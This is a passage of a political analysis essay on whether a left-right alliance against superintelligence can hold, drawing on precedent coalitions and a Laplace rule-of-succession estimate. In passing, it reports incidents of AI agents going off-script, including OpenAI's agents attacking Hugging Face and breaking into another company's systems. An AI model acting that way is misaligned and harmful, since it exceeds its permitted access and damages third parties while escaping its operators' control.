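Conservatives could also leave the alliance under pressure from their own side. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a social media campaign, aided by industry insiders, that presents warnings about AI as a left-wing or globalist scheme. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, found Trump's allies experimenting with blaming those warnings on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members in AI safety. Such a campaign could drive conservatives away even if no Democrat claimed the issue.

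New incidents have helped the alliance so far. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within days the leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face helped persuade Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, that systems going off-script had become an established fact.

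Incidents can also help a coalition's opponents. The market crash of 2008 helped party leaders pass the only bank rescue available. After a serious AI accident, Congress would probably also turn to whatever remedy was ready. That is more likely to be testing than a ban, because testing, unlike a ban, has sponsors in both parties.

Local fights come closest to giving the alliance the kind of interests that sustain right to repair, because homeowners who fear higher electricity bills can join without having a view on superintelligence. The Pro-Human Assembly in September launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations that plans to lobby state legislatures in January, and the conservative group Humans First is running a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour, according to World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026).

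A homeowner who joined the alliance over electricity bills can leave once those bills are under control. In September the House was due to vote on a Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to shield customers from the energy costs of new data centers. Organic food companies faced a similar choice in 2016 and accepted a federal law that met their needs but not those of their allies.

The local campaigns might matter more for their direct effect, because opponents of data centers could slow AI down considerably without agreeing on a ban. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data center capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

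### Conservatives and progressives on working together

Writers on both sides disagree about whether the alliance is a good idea. Day, a senior editor at *The American Conservative*, is embarrassed to agree with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein but does so anyway. This puts him at odds with his magazine's executive director and with what he calls a developing right-wing consensus. Nicastro, another senior editor at the magazine, also wants conservatives to act, but he doubted that bipartisanship would survive Trump's posts calling AI risk a hoax.

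Other conservatives have a grievance that might make them look for new partners. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues that Big Tech runs Trump's coalition and has deceived social conservatives. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, reports that in January 2026 the writer Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism, said Sanders might one day team up on AI with Marsha Blackburn or Ron DeSantis, though Allen doubted that politics could solve the problem. Eight months later, Blackburn and Sanders spoke at the same assembly.

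On the left, the World Socialist Web Site objects to any shared platform, arguing that Sanders and union leaders are making the far right respectable and diverting public anger from Trump. It also distrusts the organizer, the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from another technology billionaire in 2021.

Liberal columnists have a more ordinary reason to work without conservatives. Rubin (2026), in *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls*, calls the Republican Party captive to Silicon Valley donors and wants Democrats to take up the threat from AI. That might elect more people who favor regulation, but it would also give Republicans in the alliance less reason to stay. Heer (2025) thought Democrats would first have to replace their own pro-corporate leaders.

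The precedents suggest that dislike between partners is a smaller danger than these arguments imply. The Christian Coalition and MoveOn got along well. Left-wing signers abandoned the cloning petition mostly because they hadn't understood the bill, and the GMO campaign split over the terms of a law. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) reported that Sanders and Bannon propose very different policies, and a disagreement like that is closer to what has broken coalitions before.

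### Turning nine cases into a number

When forecasters have only a few cases, they sometimes use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If k of n past attempts succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is estimated as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures doesn't produce a forecast of zero. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2.

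If success means that a coalition both lasted and won, right to repair is the only success among the nine, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/11 (18 percent) chance that the next coalition succeeds. If success requires only that some prominent members of each wing still made the demand years later, surveillance reform, Big Tech antitrust and the Fed audit also count, and the chance rises to 5/11 (45 percent).

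Neither figure is the probability that the alliance against superintelligence will last. The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success, that no outcome affects another, and that every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before the first case. Even if all that were true, nine cases would leave the chance of success very uncertain. It would have a 90 percent probability of lying between about 4 and 39 percent if one case had succeeded, and between about 22 and 70 percent if four had.

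The assumptions are also false, because the nine cases weren't drawn at random. People remember coalitions that won a dramatic vote or broke up in public, and forget those that quietly got a small bill passed or dissolved before a reporter noticed. The nine omit the 1999 alliance against police seizures of property and the 2003 campaign against media mergers. They include the TikTok law, although its supporters came mostly from the center. Dropping that case alone would raise the two figures to 20 and 50 percent.

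The cases also overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence. Trump's decisions shaped the TikTok outcome, Gail Slater's removal and the 2026 surveillance fight, and Sanders appears in at least five of the nine cases. Campaigners learn from one another too. If the new AI coalition concentrates on state legislatures because right to repair won there, its chances depend partly on that earlier result.

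The estimate depends most on how success is defined. If success means surviving party conflict, only surveillance reform has clearly succeeded, which also gives 18 percent but with a different successful case. Someone could make the alliance look either doomed or promising by choosing among reasonable definitions. The cases are more useful for identifying what might break the alliance than for calculating its odds.

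### What the earlier coalitions did not face

Supporters' fear that superintelligence could kill everyone may not be enough to stop them from following their parties, although it is a much stronger reason to defy a party than wanting to fix a tractor. The freeze movement also feared the end of civilization, and it faded within a few years. Barber and Pope's experiment also suggests that caring strongly about an issue makes voters only somewhat less likely to follow a party cue.

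Part of the left rejects the premise that superintelligence is a real prospect. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes talk of superintelligence as Silicon Valley hype that rests on cult-like beliefs. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* reports that many left-wing writers and magazines treat language models as elaborate autocomplete. That description is hard to reconcile with agents that break into another company's systems, but people who believe it have no reason to support a ban on superintelligence, however much they dislike the companies.

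Rivalry with China poses a problem that the nuclear freeze also faced with the Soviet Union. Forsberg had a decent answer, which was to ask for a halt that would bind both sides and that each could verify. The Sanders-Casar bill would begin in the United States while seeking agreements with other countries. Mitchell describes a national security faction on the right that distrusts AI companies partly because they want to sell technology to China. Its members might gladly restrict those companies but refuse to trust a Chinese promise to stop. The international agreement needed to make a ban effective could therefore drive away some of its conservative supporters.

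A permanent ban would lack the recurring deadlines that have helped surveillance reformers, though once the ban passed, the lack of deadlines would favor its supporters. A permanent ban would also be harder to pass, because a legislator who might accept a five-year halt has to decide about all future AI at once. And the ban would have to hold every year, while a repair law can do some good even if half the manufacturers ignore it.

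The developers' requests for limits have the least precedent. In most of the nine cases, the companies that a rule would restrict fought it, but the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI are now asking for restrictions. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes VandeHei and Allen's conclusion that these companies don't trust themselves or each other in an open race, then raises the familiar suspicion of regulatory capture.

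AI leaders' support may not be worth much to a campaign for a ban. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers were losing patience with them and coming to see them as a political liability. Their companies also need to grow. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), a LessWrong post by themayadecline, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce profits, and concludes that the AI laboratories won't be allies once substantial limits are being considered. themayadecline advises Guardrails Alliance and managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York.

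If the developers accept mandatory testing, as food companies accepted a weak disclosure rule, Congress becomes much more likely to pass a law that both parties can vote for. Members of the alliance would then have to decide whether to support testing as a first step or oppose it as permission to build superintelligence, much as supporters of a total cloning ban opposed a partial one.
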